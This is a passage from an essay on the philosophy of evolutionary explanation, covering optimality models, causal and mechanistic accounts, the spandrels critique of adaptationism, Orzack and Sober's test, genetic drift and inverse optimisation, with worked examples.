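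Besides arguing that accurate prediction is not enough, Rice raised two objections to Potochnik's earlier work. The first was that leaving out causes does not automatically make a model more general. Charnov's sex-ratio formula, for example, includes two costs that the bare prediction of an even ratio leaves out, yet it covers more species. The second concerned Potochnik's claim that optimality models represent one part of the causal process. Rice objected that they omit the step-by-step process entirely. Potochnik's later account largely avoids this problem, because it requires an explanation to show only what the outcome depends on and how widely that dependence holds, which can be done without tracing any steps.

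### What would have been different

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward proposed that an explanation should let us say how the outcome would have differed if the factors it cites had been different. For a causal explanation, the difference has to come from an intervention, which is roughly a change to one factor that affects the outcome only through that factor.

Potochnik's example is a cup of coffee that has cooled to the temperature of the office, 70 degrees Fahrenheit. If the coffee had started hotter, it would still be at 70 degrees by now. If the office had been warmer, the coffee would be warmer too. The office's temperature, not the coffee's starting temperature, therefore explains why the coffee is at 70 degrees.

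We can do the same with the sex ratio:

| Change | Stable share of males |
|---|---|
| Start with 70% males instead of 20% | Still one half |
| Make a son 10% more costly than a daughter | 48% |
| Make a son three times as costly | One quarter |
| Have two mothers share each host, with mating only inside it | One quarter |

As Sober points out, changing the starting point does not change the equilibrium. Changing the costs or the mating arrangements does, so the explanation passes the first part of Woodward's test. Rice accepts this but disputes whether these changes count as interventions on a cause.

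Rice argues that optimality explanations are not causal, because they depend on trade-offs, and a trade-off is neither an event nor a property that brings anything about. It also seems hard to change a trade-off by itself. To change the one in Parker's model, we would apparently have to make it possible for a fly to spend the same minute on two tasks.

This argument conflates the existence of a trade-off with its terms. No experiment could let a mother spend the same food on both a son and a daughter. But how much food a son needs is a physical fact that could change, for example if a new parasite made sons hungrier. Similarly, a dung fly cannot spend the same minute on two activities, but females can become scarcer. Charnov's formula contains the terms of the trade-off, C2/C1.

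Changing C2/C1 therefore counts as an intervention on a cause, at least in principle, though it might be hard to do cleanly in practice. Whatever makes sons take more resources to raise might also make more of them die young, which would change the average resources spent per son again. Rice is right that factors in living things are interdependent in this way, but this is true of most causes in biology, and researchers deal with it by measuring the side effects.

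The number of mothers per host is easier to vary. Sober mentions a parasitic wasp, *Nasonia vitripennis*, whose females adjust their mix of sons and daughters to the number of other mothers. This shows that the number of mothers can vary and make a difference to the sex ratio. The adjustment happens within one generation, though, so it is not an example of a population evolving to a new equilibrium.

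Sober's later work also suggests that equilibrium explanations can be causal. He compares the effect of mating arrangements on the sex ratio with the effect of smoking on cancer. Inbreeding raises the probability of a surplus of females, and biologists can test this by comparing populations that are otherwise similar. If smoking is a cause, so is the mating arrangement. This is consistent with his earlier paper, which denied only that Fisher's argument describes the population's actual history. Much of the dispute is about whether an explanation must describe that history to count as causal. Woodward is right, by his own standard, to count Sober's example as causal.

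### Does a model have to match a mechanism?

David Kaplan and Carl Craver, who write about explanation in neuroscience, require more than Woodward does. They hold that an explanatory model must "reveal the causal structure of the mechanism" (quoted in Rice). The things in the model must correspond to the mechanism's parts and what they do, and the dependencies in the model must correspond to causal relations among those parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* defines a mechanism as an organised system of causal factors that work together to produce some effect.

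Charnov's formula does badly by this standard. It contains two average costs and a ratio, and no part of any animal corresponds to the ratio. We could treat the whole population as the mechanism, with parents and offspring as its parts, but the formula gives only the equilibrium their interactions reach. Kaplan and Craver would have to say that the formula predicts the sex ratio without explaining it.

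In mammals we know the mechanism quite well. About half of a father's sperm carry an X chromosome and half carry a Y, and the sperm that fertilises the egg determines the offspring's sex. This explains why about half of this year's births are male, but not why birds, in which the mother's chromosomes determine sex, often have even ratios too. Rice quotes two biologists who compare explanations that hold across different mechanisms with the principles of bridge-building, which apply whether the bridge is made of rope or steel.

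People were already arguing about both questions in the eighteenth century. In 1710 the physician John Arbuthnot showed that London had christened more boys than girls in each of 82 years, and took this as evidence of divine design. Nicolas Bernoulli replied that the figures fit an 18 in 35 chance of each birth being a boy. Abraham de Moivre accepted the number but asked who had made a die with 18 white faces and 17 black ones. Sober points out that Bernoulli was describing the process that produces each birth, while de Moivre wanted to know why that process has those odds. Fisher's argument addresses de Moivre's question, and the demand for a matching mechanism seems to me too strict for that question.

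But the mechanism still matters, because it might have produced an even ratio by itself. If parents in some species of mammal do not differ heritably in their mix of sons and daughters, Fisher's conditions fail, and the ratio may be even because of how sperm form. Selection would still have led to an even ratio if parents had differed, but that would not make it the reason this species has one. To find out whether selection is the reason, a biologist would have to look for heritable differences between parents, or find species in which sons and daughters require different amounts of parental investment and see whether the ratio shifts accordingly or stays at one half.

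## Gould and Lewontin's critique of adaptationism

A mammal species might have an even sex ratio because of how sperm form, even though selection would have produced the same one. In 1979 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin accused biologists of habitually ignoring such possibilities. Their paper, *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm*, attacked the "adaptationist programme", the practice of dividing an organism into traits and proposing an advantage for each. They said this practice had dominated evolutionary thought in England and the United States for 40 years.

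Gould and Lewontin accepted that natural selection happens, and Sober points out that they ranked it as the most important mechanism of evolution. Gould says in *The Pattern of Life's History* that he wrote nearly all of their paper and aimed it at the idea that selection explains everything about the form of organisms.

### The church in Venice

The main dome of St Mark's Basilica rests on four round arches that form a square. At each corner, two arches curve away from each other, leaving a space that is broad at the top and narrows to a point at the bottom. Gould and Lewontin called these spaces spandrels. Setting a dome on four arches always creates four of them, whether or not the builders have a use for them. In St Mark's, each contains a mosaic of one of the four evangelists, with a biblical river beneath him. A visitor might wrongly conclude that the builders arranged the arches to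 make room for the evangelists.

Biologists now also use "spandrel" for a by-product, a trait that exists only because selection favoured something else. The other half of the title refers to Dr Pangloss, the character in Voltaire's *Candide* who says that we have noses in order to wear spectacles. In *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?*, the biologist Ernst Mayr (1983) thought the name unfair, because Pangloss believed in a creator who could make nothing less than perfect, whereas selection only has to make an organism slightly better than its competitors.

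The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1995), in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, disputed the architectural example. The builders in Venice supported the dome with smooth curved triangles, called pendentives, but they could have used brackets or squinches, which are small arches across the corners. Dennett argued that they chose pendentives because these make a good surface for mosaics, and that pendentives are therefore adaptations. Gould replied in *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype* (1997) that he and Lewontin were referring to the number and roughly triangular shape of the spaces, which follow from the arches.

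Gould and Lewontin can be right about the arches and Dennett about the mosaics, because they answer different contrastive questions. The arches explain why there are four tapering spaces rather than three or six, and the mosaics may explain why the builders filled them with smooth surfaces rather than brackets. Dennett showed that calling something a by-product is too vague until we say which of its features we mean. But whether biologists mistake by-products for adaptations does not depend on what the builders in Venice could have done.

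### Choosing the trait

An optimality model compares alternative versions of a trait, so the biologist first has to decide what counts as a trait. Copulation time in dung flies is a reasonable choice, because it can vary while the rest of the fly stays the same. Gould and Lewontin thought the human chin was a bad choice. They described it as the product of two growth fields in the lower jaw, one around the teeth and one in the bone below. The chin sticks out because the two fields grow by different amounts. If we compare faces with and without chins while holding the rest of the jaw fixed, we may be comparing options that no human ancestor had. Researchers face the same choice when they decide which parts of a trained network need their own explanation.

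Mayr agreed that it would be absurd to seek an advantage in every tiny component, but denied that most evolutionists did so. He thought Gould and Lewontin had refuted a careless way of carrying out the programme but left the programme itself intact. He recommended studying single traits first and moving to larger parts of the organism only if every test of a single trait fails. He said selection produced the chin indirectly, by acting on both growth fields.

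That last reply changes the question. Selection on the jaw may well be part of the reason people have chins, but this doesn't support the claim that chins evolved because they were attractive or made the jaw stronger. Mayr's order of work is also risky when the biologist has picked the wrong trait, because they could find a plausible advantage for the chin before anyone thinks of studying the jaw.

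Sober makes the more exact point that the chin can be a by-product even if the jaw is the best of the available jaws. Finding that a trait is a by-product is therefore a reason to doubt the modeller's choice of trait, but it does not settle whether the fittest available type evolves.

### When an adaptive explanation fails

Gould and Lewontin's other main charge was that biologists who give up one adaptive explanation always replace it with another adaptive explanation. They closely examined a study in which the biologist David Barash put a stuffed male bluebird near two nests while the resident males were away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The returning males attacked the stuffed bird and their own mates the first time, but did so much less after the eggs were laid. Barash reasoned that a rival threatens a male's paternity only before the eggs are laid.

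Gould and Lewontin suggested that the males might simply have learned that the model was harmless. Barash could have tested this by showing some males the model for the first time after the eggs were laid. Another team repeated the experiment with a related species and found no attacks on mates at any stage. They proposed that replacement mates are scarcer in that species, so a male would be worse off if he drove his mate away. On that account, the behavior of both species would be adaptive.

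Mayr saw nothing wrong with trying another hypothesis when the first fails. He compared this to research on how birds find their way home, which tested the sun, the stars, magnetism and smell in turn. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because birds do get home and so some method of navigation must exist. Ruling out one candidate therefore makes the others more likely. But a trait may have no advantage, so ruling out one proposed advantage should also make it somewhat more likely that there is none.

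Mayr also wanted to try selection first because he thought that biologists could probably never prove that chance produced a trait, but could make selection a probable cause by showing that it would favour the trait. But selection can favour a trait that it did not produce, as the sex ratio of mammals shows.

He was more convincing when he said that biologists can test adaptive hypotheses. Unrelated fleas that live on the same kind of host often have similar bristles and spines. The entomologist Robert Traub found that these matched the host's hair so closely that he could tell something about the hair from a glance at a new species of flea. This pattern would be hard to explain if the bristles were by-products of something unrelated to the host.

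Sober distinguishes two claims that critics conflate when they call adaptationism untestable. The first is a particular explanation, such as Fisher's account of the sex ratio, which makes predictions that can fail and would be hard to replace with another that fits as many species. The second is that some unknown adaptive explanation exists. This is much harder to refute, but so is the claim that some unknown by-product explanation exists. In both cases, Sober's remedy is to find a specific explanation that the evidence supports, which will count against the rival claim. This answers the charge that adaptationism is unscientific, but it doesn't excuse the bluebird researchers for omitting an easy control.

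### Five other explanations

Gould and Lewontin listed five kinds of explanation that biologists neglect. Each causes trouble at a different point in an optimality argument.

Genetic drift is the simplest alternative to adaptation. Around 1775 a typhoon left roughly twenty people alive on Pingelap, a Pacific atoll. One survivor apparently carried a gene variant that causes total colour-blindness in people who inherit two copies, and the condition is now thousands of times more common there than in most of the world. A calculation that colour vision is better than colour-blindness would still be correct, but the optimisation assumption fails because the fitter type did not take over.

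A trait can also change because selection acts on something correlated with it. Gould and Lewontin's example was the tiny front legs of *Tyrannosaurus*. They did not doubt that the animal used them for something, but suggested that the legs shrank because of how growth in different parts of the body is linked, as the head and hind legs became larger. A standard equation from genetics shows how this works. Over one generation,

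change in legs = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂

where β₁ is the strength of selection on head size, β₂ is the strength of selection on front-leg length, G₂₂ is the heritable variation in leg length and G₁₂ measures how far the two traits vary together through inheritance. Suppose, purely for illustration, that G₂₂ is 1, G₁₂ is −0.5 and β₁ is 0.2. If leg length makes no difference to fitness, the legs shrink by 0.1. If longer legs would be slightly better, with β₂ at 0.05, they still shrink by 0.05.

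A model of the best leg length uses the wrong trait here because it leaves out the head. The correlation between head and legs need not last. Mayr notes that many studies have shown that selection can alter the proportions of the body. A harmful by-product should therefore persist only while selection on the other trait continues or the link between them is hard to break. Biologists can test this kind of explanation too, by looking for the link in the heads and front legs of related species.

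The third item on the list separates selection from adaptation. Imagine a mutation that doubles the number of eggs an insect lays, in a population whose food supply limits the number of adults. Carriers of the mutation leave more surviving offspring than their neighbours, so it spreads. Once every insect has it, they all lay twice as many eggs and the extra young starve. Selection has favoured the fitter type without making the insects any better at living in their environment. An optimality model whose currency is relative reproductive success would predict this correctly, but one whose currency is efficient use of food would not, so a correct prediction depends on choosing the right currency.

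A trait can also fit its environment without having been selected for. Many corals and sponges have shapes that suit the water currents around them, and a current can produce the right shape by affecting how the animal grows. The shape may be the best one available even though it did not result from selection among inherited shapes. This does not affect the optimality calculation, but it removes the usual reason for believing the optimisation assumption. Selection may have produced the capacity to grow in response to currents, but then that capacity is the trait that needs an optimality model.

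Fourth, several solutions may be equally good. Lewontin (1978), in *Adaptation*, gives the example of rhinoceroses, which have one horn in India and two in Africa. Horns may well help against predators, but there's no reason to think that one is better in India and two are better in Africa. The two populations probably began with slightly different variation, and selection took each to a nearby fitness peak. An optimality model could therefore explain why rhinos have horns without explaining how many they have. Similarly, comparing losses does not explain which feature the tiny network stores as a negative number.

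The last possibility is that organisms find a use for a by-product after it has appeared. When a snail's shell coils around an axis, it often leaves a hollow down the middle. A few species keep their eggs there. Gould argued that the hollow comes from the coiling and that brooding came later. We might calculate correctly that the hollow is the best place for the eggs, and selection may even have enlarged it in the brooding species, but neither would explain why snails have a hollow. The error is to assume that optimisation also explains the trait's origin.

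A trait that gains a new use need not have started as a by-product. Sober mentions sea turtles, which dig nests with forelimbs that evolved long before any turtle nested on a beach. He doesn't count such cases against adaptationism, since selection could have shaped the limb for both uses at different times. But they do show that a trait's origin can't be inferred simply from its present use.

Mayr claimed that all these alternatives depend on selection in the end. This is true of the dinosaur's legs, the insect's eggs and the rhino's horns, but not of drift. His own list of limits on selection includes chance events, whose importance he said nearly all evolutionists had underestimated. Even where selection is involved, that does not make the original explanation correct. If the front legs of *Tyrannosaurus* shrank as its head grew, it is a mistake to say they were short because short legs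 were best, even if selection enlarged the head.

### Optimality as a working assumption

Dennett's more general defence compares biology to reverse engineering. Someone taking apart an unfamiliar machine assumes that its parts have purposes, and would hardly know where to start otherwise. Mayr makes a similar point about physiology, where asking what the valves in the veins were for helped William Harvey discover the circulation of the blood. Dennett adds that we can recognise a by-product only once we understand what the parts around it do. This is a good answer to anyone who wants biologists to stop asking about function, but it does not address the complaint that they accept an explanation as soon as it sounds plausible. A reverse engineer also knows that somebody designed the machine, while a biologist cannot assume that selection shaped each part.

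John Maynard Smith, in a 1978 review of optimisation in evolution, defended the optimality assumption on different grounds. He said that biologists use optimality models, as the dung fly researchers did, to test their ideas about a particular animal rather than the general claim that nature optimises. This answers the charge of untestability for a particular model, since those ideas can turn out to be wrong. But it is not evidence that organisms are in fact optimal, and a biologist who only ever revises the constraints will never discover that a trait is a by-product. Sober therefore distinguishes adaptationism as a method from adaptationism as a claim about nature, and holds that the success of the method does not establish the claim.

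Even when the fittest available type has plainly won, selection may explain only part of the outcome. Suppose a population has to pass through a less fit form to reach a better one. Drift carries it through the worse form, and selection then spreads the better one. The philosopher Rose Novick, in *One Kind of Adaptationism*, uses a case like this to separate two questions. Selection explains why the population has the better form rather than the other forms available at the end, but not why the better form became available. Novick also argues that every kind of adaptationism that philosophers distinguish relies on treating adaptation as the central problem of evolution. Gould and Lewontin were asking for more attention to how forms become available, which optimality models leave out because they begin with the available options.

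### Drift and efficient neural codes

Neuroscientists have had a similar dispute. In 1961 Horace Barlow proposed the efficient coding hypothesis, which holds that sensory neurons represent an animal's natural surroundings efficiently, perhaps with as few electrical impulses as possible. The hypothesis has empirical support. For example, when researchers compute the sparsest way to encode natural sounds, the result closely resembles the responses of real auditory neurons. Kim (2022), in *Evolution as Explanation*, accepts much of this evidence but objects that neuroscientists use natural selection to explain whatever they find. Barlow, for example, first argued that efficient codes avoid redundancy and decades later argued that redundancy was useful, appealing to selection both times.

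Kim proposes drift as an alternative and gives a way to estimate when it matters. Let Nₑ be the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised, randomly mating population that would drift as fast as the real one. Suppose gene version A has a fitness advantage s over version a, and mutations from a to A are m times as common as mutations in the other direction. In the long run, the odds that the population has A rather than a are

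P(A)/P(a) = m exp(2Nₑs)

If s is much smaller than 1/Nₑ, the exponential is close to 1 and only the mutation rates matter. Kim estimates that vertebrates have effective populations of 10,000 to 100,000 and invertebrates of 100,000 to a million. With equal mutation rates and an advantage of one part in 100,000, the formula gives:

| Effective population size | Odds in favour of the better version |
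|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 100,000 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 1,000,000 | About 485 million to 1 |

Drift can therefore easily overcome a tiny advantage in a vertebrate, but it cannot explain every departure from an optimum. In the illustrative dung fly model, a male that leaves five minutes early loses about half a per cent of his rate of gain. Even if we halve that loss because only males bear it, and take the smallest population in Kim's range for invertebrates, Nₑs is about 250. Selection would be far stronger than drift, so the flatness of the peak explains the five-minute discrepancy less well than it first seemed to.

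Small populations should also make animals' neural codes inefficient, but Kim admits that this looks false. To explain this, Kim proposes dividing an organism into levels, from genes up to behaviour. Selection acts most strongly on whatever deals directly with the environment, and lower levels can drift as long as the higher ones still work. Kim's example is a small group of neurons that controls the rhythm of a lobster's gut. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of this circuit, and about 4 million produced a realistic rhythm from very different internal settings. This is good evidence that many settings work equally well, which is Gould and Lewontin's point about equally good peaks. It does not show that drift produced the settings lobsters have, because the researchers varied a model and did not follow a population.

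The vertebrate eye is Kim's boldest case. Light has to pass through several layers of nerve cells before it reaches the light-sensitive ones, and the optic nerve leaves a blind spot where it passes through the retina. Spiders have lens eyes with the light-sensitive cells in front and no blind spot, so a better arrangement is possible. Kim suggests that drift contributed to the vertebrate arrangement, and criticises researchers who keep looking for advantages in it, such as saving space.

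The criticism is fair, but the explanation fits Kim's own theory badly. The retina deals directly with the environment, so selection on it should be strong. Kim also speculates that the arrangement began in ancient animals with large populations, where drift would have been weak. Alternatively, the first steps towards the vertebrate eye may have been harmless in a very simple eye, and later changes may have made reversing them harmful. In that case selection could have kept improving the eye while leaving it at a local optimum. We can't tell from modern population sizes which account is right, because all vertebrates inherited the arrangement from a common ancestor. Biologists would learn more by comparing eyes that evolved independently and checking whether the worse designs appeared in smaller populations.

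## Kinds of adaptationism and how an optimality claim is tested

Mayr and Dennett defended adaptationism largely as a way of doing research, while much of Gould and Lewontin's criticism was aimed at a belief about what selection has achieved. In *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, Godfrey-Smith (2001) argues that the debate has lasted so long partly because people use "adaptationism" for three claims that need different kinds of evidence.

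### What adaptationists claim

Empirical adaptationism is the claim that selection is powerful and widespread, that few constraints limit the variation it works on, and that selection alone is therefore enough to predict and explain most of what evolves. Methodological adaptationism is advice to biologists to begin by looking for adaptation and good design. Explanatory adaptationism is the view that evolutionary biology's most important task is to explain the apparent design of organisms and their fit to their surroundings, and that selection explains both.

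Someone can accept any one of these and reject the others. Godfrey-Smith suspects that Richard Dawkins accepts the explanatory claim but not the empirical one. The geneticist Motoo Kimura argued that most genetic variation at the molecular level comes from mutation and drift. This contradicts empirical adaptationism, at least for molecules, but it is compatible with the explanatory claim, because nobody thinks drift built the eye. Selection might explain all apparent design even if it caused only 1% of molecular change.

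Biologists can test the empirical claim by checking whether species usually resemble their close relatives or more distant relatives that live the same way. Ancestry has limited selection if they resemble their close relatives, while selection has outweighed the influence of ancestry if they resemble the species that live as they do. Biologists can also compare the predictions of models with and without selection.

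The evidence for methodological adaptationism is its track record. Mayr claimed that asking what an organ is for had led to every advance in physiology. Godfrey-Smith accepts this kind of argument but points out that a method can stop working, or can encourage bad habits even as it succeeds. The method's successes may also be unrepresentative. Maynard Smith said that biologists generally choose to analyse the function of traits that are unlikely to be neutral. This is sensible, but it makes successes with feeding behaviour weak evidence about other traits, such as skull shape.

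It is hard to see what observation could count for or against explanatory adaptationism. Toenails are as real as eyes and also evolved, so finding eyes more interesting may only reflect our own interests. Dawkins and Dennett reply that apparent design was the best argument for a creator until Darwin explained it. Godfrey-Smith agrees, but says this makes selection important to philosophy without making it more powerful in an evolving population. That seems right, so the importance of eyes doesn't show that selection shaped some other trait.

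The philosopher Tim Lewens, whose list Novick works through, counts seven kinds of adaptationism. He divides the empirical claim into three and the methodological claim into two, keeps the explanatory claim, and adds optimism that biologists can find out what traits are for and where they came from.

### Orzack and Sober's test

Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, proposed a way to test the empirical claim one trait at a time. They distinguish three statements about a trait T:

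- U (ubiquitous): selection played some role in the evolution of T.
- I (important): selection was an important cause of the evolution of T.
- O (optimal): selection is a sufficient explanation of the evolution of T, and T is locally optimal.

A trait is "locally optimal" if it is the best of the variants available to the population. Elephants' inability to escape predators by flying doesn't count against the optimality of their defenses, because flight was not an available variant. Orzack and Sober define adaptationism as the claim that O is true of most traits above the molecular level.

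The earlier table of odds under drift shows how the three statements differ. For a gene version with an advantage of one part in 100,000, selection plays a role in a population of 10,000, but a very small one. In a population of 100,000, selection is important, but a biologist who ignored drift would be wrong about one time in eight. In a population of a million, ignoring drift makes almost no difference.

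To test O, a biologist builds a censored model, which includes selection and leaves out all other evolutionary factors, such as drift, mutation, migration and genetic constraints. Parker's dung fly model is an example. It still needs fixed background facts, such as how long a male takes to find a female. If adding the missing factors would not significantly improve the model's predictions, selection is a sufficient explanation.

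Orzack and Sober insist on a statistical test of whether the model's quantitative predictions fit the data. Many biologists had checked only whether a trait differed in the predicted direction, or had judged the fit by eye. Two researchers saw "incredible precision" in data on wasp sex ratios, while a third saw "a great deal of scatter" in the same data.

Orzack and Sober also require that individuals fit the model equally well. Fisher's argument shows why this matters, since it explains a population's sex ratio but not the make-up of each family. If families differ in their mix of sons and daughters, Orzack and Sober would accept I but not O. Godfrey-Smith would not count such a population against empirical adaptationism, since selection alone still predicts the sex ratio it reaches. Both positions are reasonable but address different questions, so a biologist has to say whether the model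 is meant to explain the population or its members.

Orzack and Sober looked at hundreds of tests of optimality models and found only two sets of studies that met both requirements. One set was on a digger wasp, *Sphex ichneumoneus*. A female either digs a nest or enters one that another female has dug, and makes about a dozen such choices in her life. In New Hampshire, the observed mix of digging and entering matched the predicted one, and individual females did not differ significantly in their mix. Orzack and Sober therefore accepted O for that population, but the same model failed in Michigan.

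The New Hampshire result is weaker than it looks, because a dozen choices are too few to estimate one wasp's tendencies precisely. A female equally likely to dig or enter will enter four to eight times in twelve choices about 85% of the time, so fairly large differences between females could go unnoticed. Orzack and Sober themselves warn that too few observations make individuals look alike.

The other set of studies examined the parasitic wasp *Nasonia vitripennis*. Researchers bred 12 strains, each descended from one wild female, and measured how each strain adjusted its sex ratio to circumstances. Most strains shifted in the direction the models predicted, but the models' numerical predictions were inaccurate, and some strains came closer to them than others. Orzack and Sober accepted I and rejected O, and suspected that the wasps' genetics had kept them from the optimum.

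By this standard, the dung fly comparison could support I at best, because it compares one prediction (41 minutes) with one average (36 minutes). The later work comes closer to what Orzack and Sober ask for, because it tests the model on males of different sizes.

They also thought O was reasonable for the human sex ratio. The ratio matches the prediction at the age when people start to have children, and comparisons of families had found no genetic variation in it. But selection may have eliminated the variation, or there may never have been any, in which case Fisher's argument does not apply. Their better evidence is the surplus of boys at birth, which an even split of X and Y sperm would not produce by itself.

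A good fit doesn't rule out other explanations. Orzack and Sober mention a case where a model with selection and a model without it predict exactly the same distribution of a trait. They say that biologists then need more data, but Godfrey-Smith points out that their main statement of the test doesn't cover such cases. He would instead compare models of similar complexity, some describing selection in detail and others describing drift or development. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* points out that a model with more factors usually fits better, sometimes only because it fits the noise. Comparing models of similar complexity also deals with this problem.

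Orzack and Sober hoped that biologists would carry out 40 or 50 proper tests within about ten years. If 45 out of 50 traits turned out to be optimal, they would call adaptationism correct. Zhang (2022) reports in *Empirical adaptationism revisited* that nobody had done this 28 years later. Rice doubts that biologists use optimality models for this purpose. Potochnik, in *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World*, distinguishes a strong and a weak use of these models. Biologists who intend the strong use claim that selection was the only important influence on a trait, while those who intend the weak use claim only that the model accurately represents selection's part. Potochnik thinks biologists seldom intend the strong use.

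### When selection needs help

Zhang objects mainly to the claim that selection is usually the most important cause of a trait. In many cases, selection could not have spread the trait through the population without some other factor.

One such factor is a link between traits. Suppose a gene has one effect that raises an animal's chance of survival by 5% and another that lowers it by 2%. Selection spreads the gene because the net effect is good, and the harmful trait spreads with it. Selection would have removed the harmful trait if it had not been linked to the helpful one, but the gene would not have spread without selection. Both the link and selection were necessary, and there is no obvious way to say which contributed more. Zhang makes the same point about populations that drift through a less fit form before selection takes them to a fitter one.

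Drift can also eliminate the best variant while it is still rare. In a population with three variants, selection would then spread the second best. This must happen often, because a new beneficial mutation's chance of surviving drift is only about twice its fitness advantage. A mutation that improves fitness by 1% disappears about 98% of the time.

Zhang grants that a censored model avoids the problem of dividing up credit, because it only has to predict the outcome. But the result depends on when the model starts. If it starts after the best variant has died out, selection fully explains the outcome, whereas if it starts earlier, the model predicts the wrong winner. The philosopher Robert Brandon and the biologist Mark Rausher suggested starting when all the relevant variants exist, and Zhang accepts this for single traits.

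Results for different traits are hard to add up because the models can cover very different lengths of time. In a long-running laboratory experiment, bacteria evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen around 2003, so a model of that trait covers less than two decades. A model of how the coelacanth, a deep-sea fish, evolved to see a narrow band of blue light would cover about 200 million years. Orzack and Sober would count each as one result. Biologists also have no list of all traits from which to draw a fair sample, and the traits they have studied are the ones that interested them.

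These objections are strong against any claim about selection's importance in general, but much weaker against a claim about one trait, as long as the biologist says which variants the model compares and when it starts.

### Variants that never became available

Novick argues that every kind of adaptationism depends on the explanatory kind. The argument begins with two questions that people run together when they ask why a trait T evolved:

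- Why did T evolve, rather than the other variants that were available?
- Why did T evolve, rather than variants that never became available?

An optimality model can answer the question about available variants, but it can't explain why unavailable variants never appeared, because it compares only the options in its strategy set. Adding an unavailable variant to the set does not help. If the variant scores worse than T, we learn that it would have lost, but not why it never appeared. If it scores better, the model wrongly predicts that it should have evolved. Some variants never appear because the right mutation never happens, and others because the organism's development cannot produce them, so the explanation has to come from the study of mutation and development.

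Novick then presents adaptationists with a dilemma. They can say that selection answers only the question about available variants. A structuralist, who explains the forms of organisms by the variation that development can produce, could agree, so Novick thinks this claim is too weak to count as adaptationism. Alternatively, they can say that answering this question is enough to explain the trait, but then they have decided that the question about unavailable variants matters less, and that decision is explanatory adaptationism.

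The same dilemma applies to methodological adaptationism. Looking for adaptations first may be a good way to find them, but calling it the best way to start studying evolution assumes that adaptations are what biologists most need to find.

We can try the dilemma on an animal that Lewens invented. It runs on its hind legs, so long hind legs are an advantage. It does not use its front legs, which only get in the way if they are long. But all four legs grow together, so they are either all long or all short. Suppose the fitness values are as follows:

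| Hind legs | Front legs | Can develop? | Relative fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Short | No | 110 |
| Long | Long | Yes | 107 |
| Short | Short | Yes | 100 |
| Short | Long | No | 97 |

Selection eliminates the short-legged animals. If we treat leg length as one trait, the better of the two available variants has replaced the other, as a censored model predicts. If we treat the length of the front legs as a separate trait, the model wrongly predicts short front legs. The animal is the same in both cases, so observing it further would not tell us whether it counts for or against adaptationism.

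The contrastive questions do have definite answers. The animal has four long legs rather than four short ones because long hind legs help more than long front legs hurt. Its long hind legs come with long front legs rather than short ones because of how its legs grow. A biologist who gives both answers need not rank them. In this example, Novick is right that someone who says "selection explains the legs" either means only the first answer or assumes, without saying so, that the second is unimportant.

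The argument is less convincing as an account of empirical adaptationism in general, because structuralists are not its only opponents. Someone who thinks drift fixed many visible traits has to reject the claim that O is true of most of them, and this disagreement is about what happened rather than about which questions matter. Novick admits that the argument works by denying that the modest claims are truly adaptationism, but whether those claims are true matters more than whether they deserve the name.

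### Inferring the currency from the trait

So far the modeller has chosen a currency and worked out the best trait. The inverse problem is to start from the trait and work out the currency, which biologists, unlike engineers who train networks, do not know in advance. This problem has too many solutions. For example, if c is the duration of copulation in minutes, the currency −(c − 36)² is highest at 36 minutes, and we could write a similar formula for any other duration.

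Even sensible currencies can agree. Take the illustrative egg curve, E(c) = 1 − exp(−kc), with the k of 0.076 that put the optimum at 36 minutes for a male who maximises eggs per minute. Now suppose instead that he maximises the eggs from this one mating, minus a cost q for each minute because copulating tires him. He should stop when one more minute gains him exactly q, which gives

c = ln(k/q)/k

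With q at 0.5% of the possible eggs, the predicted duration is also about 36 minutes, so we can't tell from the observed duration which currency is right. But if females become scarcer, so that searching and guarding take 200 minutes instead of 156, the male who maximises his rate should stay for about 39 minutes, while the other should still leave after 36. To tell which currency is right, a biologist needs to change the conditions or find flies that live under different ones.

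Banga and Sager (2024), in *Generalized Inverse Optimal Control and its Application in Biology*, propose a systematic way to search for the currency. In their notation, η is the observed behaviour, φ is a candidate currency and Y is the set of possible behaviours. For each choice of φ and Y, a computer finds the best behaviour y* and measures its distance D from the data. It then looks for the choice that makes

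D(y*, η)

as small as possible. In practice the researcher supplies a list of plausible currencies and constraints, and the computer decides how much weight to give each currency and which constraints to apply. The researcher then checks the result against data that the search did not use, and may conclude that the behaviour is not optimal by any currency on the list.

Their main example is a chain of three chemical reactions in a cell, each of which needs its own enzyme. If the cell can hold only a limited total amount of enzyme and the currency is the time taken to make a given amount of product, the optimal level of each enzyme rises and then falls. Experiments on the timing of gene activity found this pattern. Researchers can also infer the currency from measured enzyme levels. A sequence of levels rules out many more currencies than a single number such as 36 minutes would.

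The search can find only currencies that someone has listed or built into the formulas it explores. A poor model of the process can also make the right currency look wrong. For example, simplified models of the reaction chain predict that enzyme levels jump between extremes, while models that include the slower process of gene expression predict smoother changes. Checking against unused data helps only if the candidates predict different results for those data. For the dung fly, setting aside half the males from one pasture would not help, because both currencies predict 36 minutes for them too.

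Pareto methods handle several currencies without requiring the researcher to weight them beforehand. An option is Pareto optimal if no other option does better on one currency without doing worse on another. *Neural Optimization* (Pallasdies, Norton and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the branches that connect a neuron's cell body to its synapses, the junctions where it meets other neurons. Short total wiring saves material and energy, but short paths from each synapse to the cell body let signals arrive sooner.

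A made-up example shows the conflict. The cell body is at (0, 0), and two synapses are at (4, 3) and (4, −3). The neuron can reach them with two separate branches, or with a shared trunk that runs along the middle and then splits in two.

| Length of shared trunk | Total wiring | Path from each synapse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 5.2 |
| 2.3 | 9.2 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 7.0 |

The top three designs are all Pareto optimal, and which is best depends on how much weight we give speed relative to wiring. The trunk of length 4 is not Pareto optimal, because separate branches use the same amount of wiring and have shorter paths. A neuron with that trunk would count against the idea that these two currencies shaped it, whatever weights we gave them.

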